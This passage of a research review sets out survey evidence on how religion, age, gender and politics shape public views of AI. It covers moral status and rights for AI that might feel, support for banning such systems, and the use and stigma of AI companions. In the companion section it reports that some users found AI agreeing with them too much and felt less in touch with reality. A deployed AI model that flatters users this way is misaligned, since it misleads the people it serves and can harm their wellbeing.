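Another Christian objection is that AI could take the place of God or of the people who speak for him. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 Vatican document that cautions against such substitution and a 2026 warning from Pope Leo against relying on AI as an oracle. They also report that Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and, after a public backlash, removed the character's clerical title within two days.

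Protestants have made a related argument about where guidance comes from. Word In Black (2026) asked Black Christians about AI and spiritual advice. Meisha Dawson, who is training to be a minister, called AI a great tool when people use it ethically but said "it's not a vehicle used by the Holy Spirit." Christians believe the Holy Spirit guides them to the truth, so on this view a chatbot could give the same answer as a pastor, word for word, and still not be offering spiritual guidance. Erricka Bridgeford, who runs a mediation center in Baltimore, sees less conflict and argues that God has long worked through tools that humans made.

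Some objections are more practical. Axios reports that a multi-university consortium found that AI systems often leave religion out when people ask about moral and personal matters, and steer people who ask about conversion toward some faiths and away from others. Developers could fix both problems, and many pastors seem to want them to. *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* (Mbah, November 2026) reports Barna research in which US pastors were overwhelmingly concerned about AI misreading the Bible, but most did not want it to avoid difficult theological questions.

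These studies provide almost no evidence of what followers of other religions think of AI. Lifeway surveyed only Protestants, and Barna's "non-Christians" combine Muslims and Jews with atheists, who presumably have different reasons for their answers. Each of Zheng and colleagues' two samples included only four Muslims and four Jews. Jackson and colleagues' country data include majority-Muslim countries, and most of the workers in their Indonesian study were Muslim, but both studies measured how religious people were rather than their views of AI.

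### Separating religion from party, age and race

Religion in the United States overlaps heavily with politics. In a Pew survey reported in Catholic World Report's *Pew report details how Americans feel about religion’s influence on government*, 75% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats had a positive view of religion's influence on American life. Pew Research Center describes white evangelical Protestants as mostly Republican-leaning, while most Black Protestants are Democrats. Comparing believers with nonbelievers therefore partly compares Republicans with Democrats, and the overlap between religion and party differs for Black and white Americans.

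Party affiliation probably doesn't explain the 12-point gap Lifeway found between churchgoers with and without evangelical beliefs. Three months earlier, Pew had found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI in daily life. Ideology could still play a part, since Castelo and Ward found in 2021 that social conservatives were less comfortable with high-stakes uses of AI.

Age matters more for Barna's result. Among millennials, 44% rated AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's, compared with 30% of all adults. That 14-point gap is twice the gap between practicing Christians and non-Christians. Age alone might explain practicing Christians' greater trust if those in the sample were younger than other respondents, but if they were older, the effect of practice would be larger than it looks.

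Churchgoers' views also divide by gender. In Lifeway's survey, 53% of men and 37% of women saw nothing wrong with their pastor using AI to help with sermons. Views differed less by attendance, with 48% of people who attended up to three times a month and 42% of those who attended more often seeing nothing wrong with it. Black churchgoers were more likely than white churchgoers (51% to 39%) to say they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI.

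Neither Lifeway nor Barna adjusted its comparisons for these traits, and the academic studies adjusted for only some of them.

| Study | Measure of religion | Age | Gender | Race | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeway Research | Attendance and evangelical beliefs | No | No | No | No |
| Barna | Affiliation and practice | No | No | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Practice and religiosity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
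| Jackson and colleagues, New Zealand | Belief in God | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A fair comparison would need a probability sample that included nonreligious people, with separate measures of affiliation, practice and religiosity. Researchers would then compare people of the same age, gender, race, education and politics, and report Black and white Protestants separately. It is harder to decide whether to control for AI use, which is part of religion's effect if regular worshippers use chatbots more because religious life has taught them to seek advice, but not if their jobs require it. Researchers should therefore report the results with and without that control.

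Even a sample as large as Pew's 5,023 adults would be too small to measure the views of members of minority religions reliably. Muslims made up just over 1% of Zheng and colleagues' respondents, and at that rate a sample the size of Pew's would include about 58 of them. The margin of error for their answers would be about 13 points, so pollsters would have to recruit extra Muslim respondents to learn how their views of AI differ from those of Christians.

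## Moral status: who would give AI systems rights

Pope Leo XIV's case for human uniqueness is about moral status, because it gives a reason why people matter for their own sake and machines do not. Researchers who survey the public usually ask instead about subjective experience and what people would owe an AI system that had it.

The question drew wide news coverage in 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since begun to assess whether its systems have welfare that people should protect. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous." Some US states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood.

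*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola, David Chalmers and colleagues, is one of the most detailed studies of public opinion on the subject. In May 2024 they asked 825 US adults on Prolific and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences the same questions. Their definition of subjective experience mentioned both perception and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

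### When people expect AI systems to feel

Some respondents estimated the chances that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, would exist by 2034, and would exist by 2100. All respondents estimated the chance that no such system would ever exist.

| Median answer, May 2024 | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Such a system exists in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
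| Will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The public's forecasts did not differ significantly from the researchers', although the public gave more weight to "never." Opinions varied widely within each group. A quarter of the public put the chance for 2100 at 24% or lower, and another quarter put it at 95% or higher.

Other respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups gave medians of 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%, but for 90% the public's median was 2075 and the researchers' was 2100. The public's 2075 is hard to take at face value because this version had no "never" option. Half of the public put the chance of "never" at 25% or more, and anyone who believes that can't consistently name a year for 90%.

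Answers also depend on how strongly a question brings feelings to mind. Early in the survey, before giving the full definition, Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI would probably have each of eight mental capacities. While 59% of the public said AI already had intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, 47% said it would never feel pleasure or pain, and 52% said it would never have emotions. Similarly, AI researchers gave a median 70% chance that a system with subjective experience would exist by 2100, but only 40% for one that could suffer, even though the definition of subjective experience mentioned pain.

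People seem to expect sentient AI much sooner in the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that Americans expect it within two to five years. But the AIMS team calculates this median without the people who think sentient AI will never exist, and counts those who think it already exists as answering zero years. The short timeline therefore leaves out many Americans who do not expect sentient AI. In late 2024, 17% of the AIMS respondents from Ipsos and other commercial panels said sentient AI existed, 45% said it did not, and 38% were not sure.

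Other surveys have found that people doubt current systems have experiences but don't rule it out for future ones. Dreksler and colleagues cite several, including Ladak and Caviola's *Digital Sentience Skepticism* (2025).

### Rights, protections and duties

Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, then to rate whether it should have various protections, rights and responsibilities. The aim was to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about how to treat it. The table shows the share who somewhat or strongly agreed with each.

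| An AI system with subjective experience should | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 48% |
| Have "computing rights," such as updates and energy | 49% | 35% |
| Receive the same respect and treatment as people | 49% | 43% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
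| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Be free to act outside others' control | 33% | 29% |

Most people would give an AI system that had feelings a person's duties but not a person's freedoms. This combination is awkward because people usually hold someone responsible only for what they had a choice about. Some respondents may have meant that somebody should answer for the harm an AI system causes, not that the system itself would deserve blame.

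Each item went to about 340 members of the public and 230 researchers, so a gap between the groups has to be at least about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 14-point gap on computing rights is well above that threshold. The researchers' greater support for legal protection barely reaches it, and might no longer be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Another question came closer to moral status itself. Respondents said whether society should protect the welfare of different groups for their own sake.

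| Society should protect their welfare for their own sake | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Businesses and organizations | 49% | 47% |
| AI systems with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI systems without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Public support for protecting AI systems doubles if the systems have subjective experience, but it is still only about level with support for protecting businesses and far below that for animals. The gap with animals may exist because respondents did not fully believe that AI systems could feel, or because they think being alive matters too. The 22% who would protect AI systems that feel nothing must have some other reason for doing so.

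The median respondent would need to be 67% confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Some researchers argue that a realistic possibility of experience is enough to justify precautions, as it is for other serious risks. Few Americans seem to accept a threshold that low, since only about a quarter said they would need 40% confidence or less. The median estimate of the chance that any such system existed in 2024 was 5%, so the typical respondent would have seen no obligation to the AI systems of the time.

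### What makes an AI system seem to matter

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how much each of the eight mental capacities contributes to a being deserving moral consideration, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). The public rated self-awareness highest (2.87), followed by emotions (2.80) and the capacity for pleasure and pain (2.76), and rated intelligence lowest (2.35). The researchers' ratings varied more across capacities, from 2.96 for emotions to 1.58 for intelligence.

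The capacity that most people already see in AI therefore counts least toward moral status. Two of the most important capacities are emotions and the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and about half the public thinks AI will never have them. If these ratings reflect how people judge moral status, smarter systems alone won't persuade many people to support AI rights, but systems that seem to have feelings might.

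Experiments can test this more directly by varying the AI system that people judge. In a conjoint experiment, participants read descriptions that combine features at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Ali Ladak and colleagues (2024) used this design to test how 11 features of an AI system affect how wrong people think it would be to harm it. A humanlike body and prosocial traits, such as recognizing emotions and cooperating, had the largest effects. Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2024) also emphasize prosocial features in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.

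Having a body or good manners does not show that a system feels anything. Developers can therefore raise or lower people's concern for an AI system through its design, without changing whether it has experiences. The participants judged written descriptions, though, and might treat a real system differently.

The first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found a similar pattern. People tended to care more about the kinds of AI they saw as more connected to humans, and exact digital copies of human brains were among the kinds that received more concern.

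How often people read or watched stories and information about AI predicted five of the six AIMS measures of moral consideration, while owning a robotic or AI device predicted none. The direction of causation is unclear, because people who already find artificial minds interesting probably watch more films about them.

Belief in AI experience might spread through AI systems' own claims to have it. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 48% of the public and 34% of researchers said an AI system's own opinion would be very or extremely important in deciding whether it had subjective experience. But a model's statements about its inner life are weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, and developers can train a model to claim or deny having them.

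The public was also more likely than researchers to think that certain jobs require subjective experience. Among the public, 68% thought an AI system would need it to work as well as a skilled human therapist, compared with 43% of researchers. The figures for acting as a fair judge were 61% and 33%. Someone who holds this view and finds a chatbot to be a good therapist has a reason to conclude that the chatbot has subjective experience, while a researcher might conclude only that therapy doesn't require it.

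### Whether to build such systems at all

The public and AI researchers disagreed most about whether anyone should create AI systems with subjective experience. Each respondent saw a random 7 of 14 statements about how to govern such systems and what risks and benefits they would bring.

| AI systems with subjective experience | Public agree | Public disagree | Researchers agree | Researchers disagree |
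|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build them | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban them | 31% | 41% | 15% | 66% |
| Governments should regulate now | 66% | 17% | 41% | 40% |
| Developers should add safeguards now | 85% | 4% | 68% | 20% |
| They would be more dangerous than other AI | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The 24-point gap on never building such systems is far larger than chance would produce. It is also larger than the 13-point gap on whether they would be more dangerous, so differing views of the danger probably don't explain all of it. Researchers may value the scientific achievement more, and a norm against building such systems could restrict their own work.

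The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to expertise. Among the researchers, 85% were men, compared with 48% of the public. 61% of researchers said they were not at all religious, compared with 33% of the public, and 54% used generative AI at least daily, compared with 19%. Dreksler and colleagues compared the groups' average answers without adjusting for these traits. Within the public, women, religious people and infrequent users of AI were all more opposed to such systems on at least some questions, so part of the gap may come from who becomes an AI researcher rather than from what researchers know.

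More of the public agreed that developers should never build such systems than that governments should ban them. Some people evidently think that building them would be wrong but do not want a law against it. Others may doubt that a ban would work. The item on safeguards drew the most agreement, partly because it did not specify whether the safeguards would protect people or the AI systems.

### Age, gender, religion and ideology

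In a supplement to their paper, Dreksler and colleagues used regression to test whether age, gender, religiosity, ideology and frequency of generative AI use predicted the public's answers. None predicted when people expected AI to have subjective experience, but several predicted how people would treat such a system.

| US adults who were | Gave more support to | Gave less support to |
|---|---|---|
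| Older | | Computing rights, autonomy, holding AI accountable |
| Women | Protecting animals and the environment | Developing such systems, waiting to regulate until they exist |
| More religious | Regulating now, banning such systems | |
| Further to the right | Protecting businesses, never regulating | Legal protection, care, computing rights, AI welfare, regulating now |
| More frequent users of AI | Legal protection, respect, care, AI welfare, building such systems | Bans, holding AI accountable |

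Dreksler and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory and did not correct for the number they ran. The five groups of regressions covered up to 38 questions, which gives about 190 associations for the public alone. If none of the traits mattered, roughly 10 associations would still be statistically significant by the usual test. The supplement describes about 40 significant associations, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set, but it could easily explain any one entry in the table. A significant association may also be small.

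Older respondents were less willing to give AI systems freedom or hold them accountable, which would make sense if they see an AI system as a tool, whatever it might feel. Frequent users were also less supportive of holding AI systems accountable, but they favored protecting them from harm. Frequent use may have led them to see chatbots as something to look after, or people who already liked AI may use it more.

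Women were more likely than men to want protection for animals and the environment, but Dreksler and colleagues mention no such difference for AI systems. Women's opposition to building AI systems with subjective experience therefore doesn't seem to come from greater sympathy for those systems. Their opposition fits the broader finding that women expect less benefit from AI, although this study did not test that explanation.

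More religious respondents gave more support to restricting AI systems that have subjective experience, but the supplement mentions no link between religiosity and the public's willingness to grant them rights. This is weak evidence against the idea that believers in the US reject AI rights because they see humans as unique, since a third of the sample chose "not at all religious," the lowest of seven points, and only 11% chose the highest. Among AI researchers, more religious respondents gave less support to treating such systems the same as people but more support to governments encouraging their development.

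Attitudes varied most consistently with ideology. People further to the right were less supportive of protecting AI systems, more supportive of protecting businesses, and less likely to want regulation now. Conservatives may support AI rights less because they are generally reluctant to add new rules or because they value AI systems less. The survey dates from May 2024, before concern about AI had shifted toward Democrats.

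The AIMS data also suggest that liberals and younger people are more concerned about the treatment of sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the differences in traits between their Ipsos and Prolific groups contributed to the gaps in the groups' attitudes. The Prolific group was more liberal, which alone should have made it more concerned, but it was less concerned. Their estimate works out to about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale for each step on a five-point ideology scale, so very liberal and very conservative people would differ by about 0.65 points. The Prolific group was also slightly younger, which had a much smaller effect in the same direction.

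### Concern for AI and fear of it

Americans showed more moral concern for AI than the AIMS team, which had expected little, had predicted. In the survey's first wave, in late 2021, Pauketat and colleagues (2022) found that 75% of 1,232 US adults agreed that sentient AI systems deserve respect. Fewer (48%) agreed that such systems belong in the "moral circle," the set of beings whose interests count, and people gave animals and the environment much more consideration. About 38% supported legal rights in Anthis and colleagues' analysis of the 2021 and 2023 waves.

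These percentages leave out people who chose "no opinion," so they overstate the share of all adults who agree. Respect is also easy to support, since it requires no sacrifice and doesn't commit anyone to a law.

In 2023 the team ran a second main wave, using the same method apart from one small change of wording (Sentience Institute), and a separate survey on AI safety. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on the safety survey, which covered 1,099 adults between May and July. Age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI were the most consistent predictors, each predicting at least five of the survey's eight attitude measures.

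The measures formed two clusters. People who saw AI as an existential risk also tended to see it as a threat to themselves and others and to support bans on new kinds of AI. People who saw more of a mind in language models tended to trust AI, feel positive about it and care about how others treat it. The two clusters were negatively correlated, so people who fear AI tend to care less about its welfare.

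Pauketat and colleagues (2023) worry that publicity about AI's dangers could reduce people's moral concern for it. This is possible, but the correlation between support for bans and lower moral consideration does not show it, because someone who regards AI as a mere machine may both distrust it and see nothing to protect. The correlation was also absent in the 2021 wave. Testing the worry would require an experiment that randomly assigned some people to read about AI risks before answering questions about AI welfare.

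In 2024, the Ipsos group scored higher than the Prolific group on all six measures that Pauketat and colleagues (2026) compared, including perceived threat and moral concern. One possible reason is that some members of commercial panels agree with most statements or choose high numbers, as careless respondents do in other opt-in surveys. If so, the Ipsos figures may overstate both fear of AI and sympathy for it.

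### Why support for a ban ranges from 31% to 66%

In the AIMS surveys, support for a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI systems rose from 58% of those with an opinion in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The total 8-point rise is much larger than the margin of error, but the rise between consecutive surveys is not. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience.

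Much of that 35-point difference comes from how the researchers counted responses. AIMS respondents chose from a six-point scale with no midpoint, and the team left out anyone with no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer and "I don't know," and kept the 28% of the public who chose either one in the total. Leaving them out raises support for a government ban from 31% to 43%, and agreement that developers should never build such systems from 41% to 57%.

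| Support for banning sentient AI or AI with subjective experience | Share |
|---|---|
| AIMS, commercial panels, late 2024 | 66% |
| AIMS, Prolific, late 2024 | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, Prolific, May 2024, only people who took a side | 43% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, Prolific, May 2024, all respondents | 31% |

By this rough estimate, the choice of panel accounts for about 9 points of the difference and the counting method for about 12. The remaining 14 points come from other differences between the two surveys run on Prolific. The recount assumes that people who gave middle answers would split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose, which may be wrong.

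Wording probably explains the rest. AIMS respondents said whether they personally supported a global ban, while Dreksler and colleagues' respondents judged what governments should do, which may have reminded them of their distrust of government. "Sentience" may also suggest more to most people than "subjective experience" does. More than half of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought sentience required emotions, self-awareness and free will, while only 49% thought it required subjective experience. People may therefore take a ban on sentient AI to mean a ban on AI with free will.

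Support for the ban also depends on the other questions in the survey. It was 69.5% in the 2023 AIMS survey on safety and 61.5% in that year's main wave. Both used the same panels and method of counting, but the safety survey's other questions dealt mainly with the risks of AI rather than its moral status.

Neither survey shows directly whether people want a ban to protect humans from AI or to prevent AI systems from suffering. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot separate these motives with their data, but the AIMS results suggest that fear of AI is more common. People who saw AI as a threat were more likely to support bans, and people who favored a bill of rights for sentient AI were less likely to favor caution. In 2021, respondents supported banning the development of sentient AI more than banning its use for labor without its consent, and most agreed that AI should be subservient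 to humans.

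## Companions: who uses them and who disapproves

The surveys on moral status mostly covered AI systems that respondents doubted existed yet. AI companions already exist, so pollsters can ask what people do with them as well as what they think. Some questions measure use (whether a person turns to AI for company), some measure openness (whether a person would consider it), and others measure whether people think companions are good or bad for society. Someone who uses a chatbot for company may still believe that society would be better off without such chatbots.

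### Who uses AI for company

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet counted as "AI companion users" in a May 2026 survey. Elon paid for the survey, YouGov interviewed 4,268 people from online panels, and three Washington Post journalists helped write the questions. Neither the university nor the newspaper sells companions, but both get more attention when the number is striking.

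The 27% figure uses a broad definition. It counts chatbot users who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One was to amuse or entertain themselves, so a person who had used ChatGPT for fun once in that time would qualify. But the Imagining the Digital Future Center describes the same 27% in a news release as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI.

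Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, also published the share of male and female companion users who named each purpose. Multiplying those shares by the 30% of men and 24% of women who were companion users gives a rough estimate of the share of all internet-using men and women who used companions for each purpose.

| Used AI in the past six months | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
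| For entertainment | 22% | 14% | 18% |
| For advice on personal matters | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| To discuss feelings | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| To share thoughts and experiences | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| For companionship when lonely | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| To roleplay scenarios | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| For romantic chat | 3% | 1% | 2% |

The 5% who sought companionship when lonely matches the share of adults who told Quinnipiac University in March that they had used AI for companionship. Men were much more likely than women to use AI for entertainment, and about as likely to ask it for personal advice or discuss their feelings with it. They were also slightly more likely to use it when lonely or for romance. The last two gaps are only 2 or 3 points, but with about 2,000 people of each sex in the screening sample, they are probably larger than chance would produce.

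Among adults under 30, 36% were companion users, as were 38% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those 65 and older. Part of this drop reflects lower chatbot use among older adults, since Pew Research Center found that chatbot use also declines after age 50, though less steeply. Companion users aged 45 and over were more likely than younger users to name entertainment as a reason (72% compared with 64%) and less likely to name loneliness (13% compared with 24%).

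The 1,000 companion users who completed Rainie and Husser's survey were 33% Democrats and 32% Republicans, but the tables don't show how many people from each party used companions in the whole screening sample. Democrats and Republicans named loneliness (18% and 19%) and romantic chat (9% and 8%) about equally often. Republicans were somewhat more likely to say they often felt better after using AI (32%, compared with 23% of Democrats), though the difference is of borderline statistical significance.

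Even among companion users, the share who see AI as a friend depends on the question. When Elon offered "just a tool" and "mostly a tool" as alternatives, 17% said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. When it asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* found an even larger spread among users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the users surveyed, 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the app, and 51% described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. In the chat logs, 93% had at least one companion-like conversation.

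A high figure from Britain probably has a similar explanation. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), from the British research institute Autonomy, reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. About half of those were regular users, and only one in four young people trusted AI companions "completely" or "quite a bit."

### Who is open to an AI friend or partner

Far fewer Americans say they want an AI friend than have used a chatbot in a friendly way. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* describes the survey with the best breakdown by group, a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults under 40 from about late 2024. When asked about an AI friend designed to provide emotional support, 57% were against it for ethical reasons or not comfortable with it, 32% had mixed feelings or were unsure, and 11% were open to it, including the 1% who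 already had one.

Men were more open than women (13% to 9%), and liberals more open than conservatives (14% to 9%). The gender gap is larger than chance would normally produce in a sample this size, and the ideology gap probably is too, although the institute does not report group sizes. In the same survey, conservatives were more likely than liberals to find AI threatening or concerning (60% to 55%). Liberals have since become more worried than conservatives, at least about human extinction, so the gap in openness may also have changed.

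The institute's mission is to strengthen marriage and family life, which gives it a reason to look for threats to marriage. Its write-up emphasizes that 21% of people who watch pornography daily were open to an AI friend, compared with 8% of those who rarely or never watch it. Only about one in ten respondents watched daily, so the 21% figure comes from roughly 200 people.

Income divided people more than gender or politics did. Among those without a partner, more than 80% of people earning at least $100,000 opposed or were uncomfortable with the idea of an AI romantic partner, compared with 64% of those earning under $40,000. Use followed a similar pattern in Elon's survey, where 24% of companion users with incomes under $50,000 turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of those with incomes of at least $100,000.

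Very few Americans of any age say they would consider an AI romantic partner. *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 92% said they were unlikely to do so, including 88% who chose "not likely at all." The polling firm Verasight ran the survey and paid for it itself. The question offered no middle answer and was not limited to single people, and a happily married person would be unlikely to consider any new partner, human or AI.

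The Institute for Family Studies asked its romance question only of people who were neither married nor living with a partner, and let them say they had mixed feelings. Of them, 71% were opposed or uncomfortable, 22% were mixed or unsure and 7% were open to the idea. The share of people who reject the idea differs between the two surveys, but in both only 7% or 8% are open to it.

There is very little data on religion. The Institute for Family Studies found that religious and secular young adults did not differ significantly on whether AI could replace real-life romance, which a quarter of all respondents thought possible. But someone can think this possible and still consider it wrong. Secular young adults were more worried about AI in general, with 60% finding it threatening or concerning, compared with 49% of religious young adults. These figures don't support the idea that religious young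 Americans are especially hostile to AI, but they don't show whether religious people object more to AI companions.

### A high estimate of AI romance among young couples

Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure for romantic use in *Secret Soulmates*. They surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and 15% said they often chatted with an AI system that acted like a committed romantic partner. Men were about 5 percentage points more likely than women to do so.

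| Measure of AI romance | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic chat in the past six months (Rainie and Husser, estimate) | Internet-using US adults | 2% |
| Open to an AI romantic partner (Institute for Family Studies) | Single US adults under 40 | 7% |
| Likely to consider an AI romantic partner (Verasight) | US adults | 8% |
| Often chat with an AI romantic companion (Willoughby and colleagues) | US adults aged 18 to 30 with a partner | 15% |

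The surveys seem to show that young people in relationships are twice as likely to chat often with an AI partner as single adults are to be open to having one, which would be odd. The respondents' ages explain some of the difference, as does the fact that the single adults were surveyed earlier. Willoughby and colleagues also cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

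Careless answers, a known problem among young adults in opt-in samples like this one, may explain more. Willoughby and colleagues used attention checks and screened for bots, but 15% of their respondents described themselves as mostly or completely homosexual, a far higher share than national surveys usually find. The report is also inconsistent about how many regular users found it easier to discuss their feelings with an AI companion than with real people, giving 68% in its summary and 88% in its main text.

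The Institute for Family Studies and the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, a Latter-day Saint university, published the report. The Wheatley Institute aims to strengthen family, religion and constitutional government, and the report calls AI romance "counterfeit." Its respondents were more accepting. Of the whole sample, 37% agreed that using a romantic AI companion while married was acceptable, and another 32% were neutral. A third considered it a form of cheating. Yet 30% of regular users said their partner did not know about their use, which suggests that some expected their partner to be less tolerant.

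### Whether companions are good for society

*Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes a YouGov survey of 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong. In the survey, 48% of people aged 18 to 24 thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness through emotional support in the next decade, compared with a quarter of those 55 and over.

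Star X Gen, a Tokyo media company, commissioned the survey and gave AFP exclusive access to the results, so it had an interest in a story about changing tastes. The question covered everything from chatbots to sex dolls, and a person might welcome one and dislike the other.

The age gap may also partly reflect differences between countries. In the survey, 50% of Indonesians expected deeper connection and sexual wellbeing to improve, compared with 34% of people in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the US, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain. Indonesia has a much younger population than Japan or Germany. If each country's sample matched its population, Indonesians would make up a larger share of the pooled young group than of the older one, and the pooled age groups would differ even if young and old people within each country agreed.

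In US data alone, young adults are not clearly more accepting of AI companions. Among single people in the Institute for Family Studies survey, Gen Z was more opposed to AI romance than millennials were (74% to 67%). Young Americans have also become the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, even though they use it heavily.

Bournemouth University says that in a larger study, three quarters of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries would use an AI chat tool as a companion and friend, far more than the 11% of young Americans who were open to an AI friend. *Who lets AI take over?* (2026), the paper behind that claim, reports that countries differed by nearly 30 points in their willingness to give AI social roles, even after adjusting for people's attitudes and circumstances. The average across countries is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. Being willing to use a chat tool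 as a companion is also a weaker commitment than wanting an AI friend.

People who use companions judge them more favorably than people who don't. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), regular users said their companions had helped their self-esteem, health and ability to get along with others, while non-users consistently judged companions harmful. This comparison can't show who is right, because someone who tried a companion and felt worse would probably have become a non-user.

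Users have doubts too. In Elon's survey, 35% of companion users said AI sometimes seemed to agree with them too much, and 15% said it made them feel less in touch with reality. A majority expected AI to increase social isolation and loneliness. One person the survey counted as a companion user wrote that the idea of AI "being anything personal is abhorrent to me."

### How people judge companion users

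Many users expect others to think less of them. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults in romantic relationships with AI described shame and secrecy. One had watched videos mocking people who use AI for emotional support and begun to wonder whether the relationship was acceptable. Another lied about using AI because his artist friends were strongly against it, so he feared disapproval of the technology as much as of the romance.

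Other interviewees reported open hostility. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users said that telling others about an AI companion could have serious consequences. Members of a therapist's own support group called the therapist "double-crazy," and another user was especially careful "in queer and progressive circles." That is one person's experience, but it suggests that liberals' greater openness in a poll doesn't guarantee that they will be accepting in person.

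Disapproval varies with culture. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes users who hid their relationships to avoid being thought delusional, and a supportive community on the Chinese social network rednote where users befriended one another. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* analyzes YouTube comments in which critics called users delusional or creepy, while some commenters asked why AI should be held to the standard of human relationships that are often dishonest themselves. Sara Megan Kay, who has written about her "husband" on the Replika app, answers critics with "We're lonely, not stupid" in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026).

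Interviews record what users fear and remember, and people who volunteer to talk about stigma may have experienced more of it than others. An experiment could measure how people judge companion users, but the closest experiments concern AI at work. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study in which 497 people imagined completing a task with either generative AI or an ordinary software tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to admit using it. These results may not apply to companions, because thinking an employee is cutting corners is different from thinking a lonely person is deluded.

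Another experiment, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested reactions to the AI rather than to its user. People felt less close to a conversation partner labeled as AI than to one labeled as human, and wrote shorter replies to it. People who cared more about the welfare of others and of nature felt closer to partners labeled human, but not to those labeled AI. The difference between these two patterns was barely significant (p = 0.043), so it is only weak evidence that values affect how people respond to companions.

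Researchers could test disapproval directly by describing the same lonely person to every respondent and varying whether that person confides in a friend, a diary or an AI companion. If they also varied the person's gender and recorded respondents' religion and politics, they could learn who disapproves, and whether people judge a man with an AI girlfriend more harshly than a woman with an AI boyfriend.

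### Companion users' views on AI rights and AI danger

People who use generative AI more often tend to be more supportive of protecting AI systems that have feelings. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, tested whether the kind of AI also matters by surveying 101 users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, and 101 users of ChatGPT. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Several of the researchers work for the Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS surveys and studies how people extend moral concern to new kinds of beings.

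| Average score for attitudes toward AI in general | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for treating AI well | 3.53 | 4.79 | 0.81 |
| Support for AI rights | 3.32 | 4.24 | 0.62 |
| Trust in AI | 4.48 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| Caution toward AI | 3.90 | 3.12 | 0.45 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.41 | 3.85 | 0.26 |

Replika users were more favorable to AI rights and less cautious about AI than heavy ChatGPT users. They also saw somewhat less threat from AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Among Replika users, 28% believed that some AI was already sentient, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users. In the AIMS survey of late 2024, 17% of respondents from Ipsos and other commercial panels believed this, so the ChatGPT users were more skeptical than a broader group of Americans.

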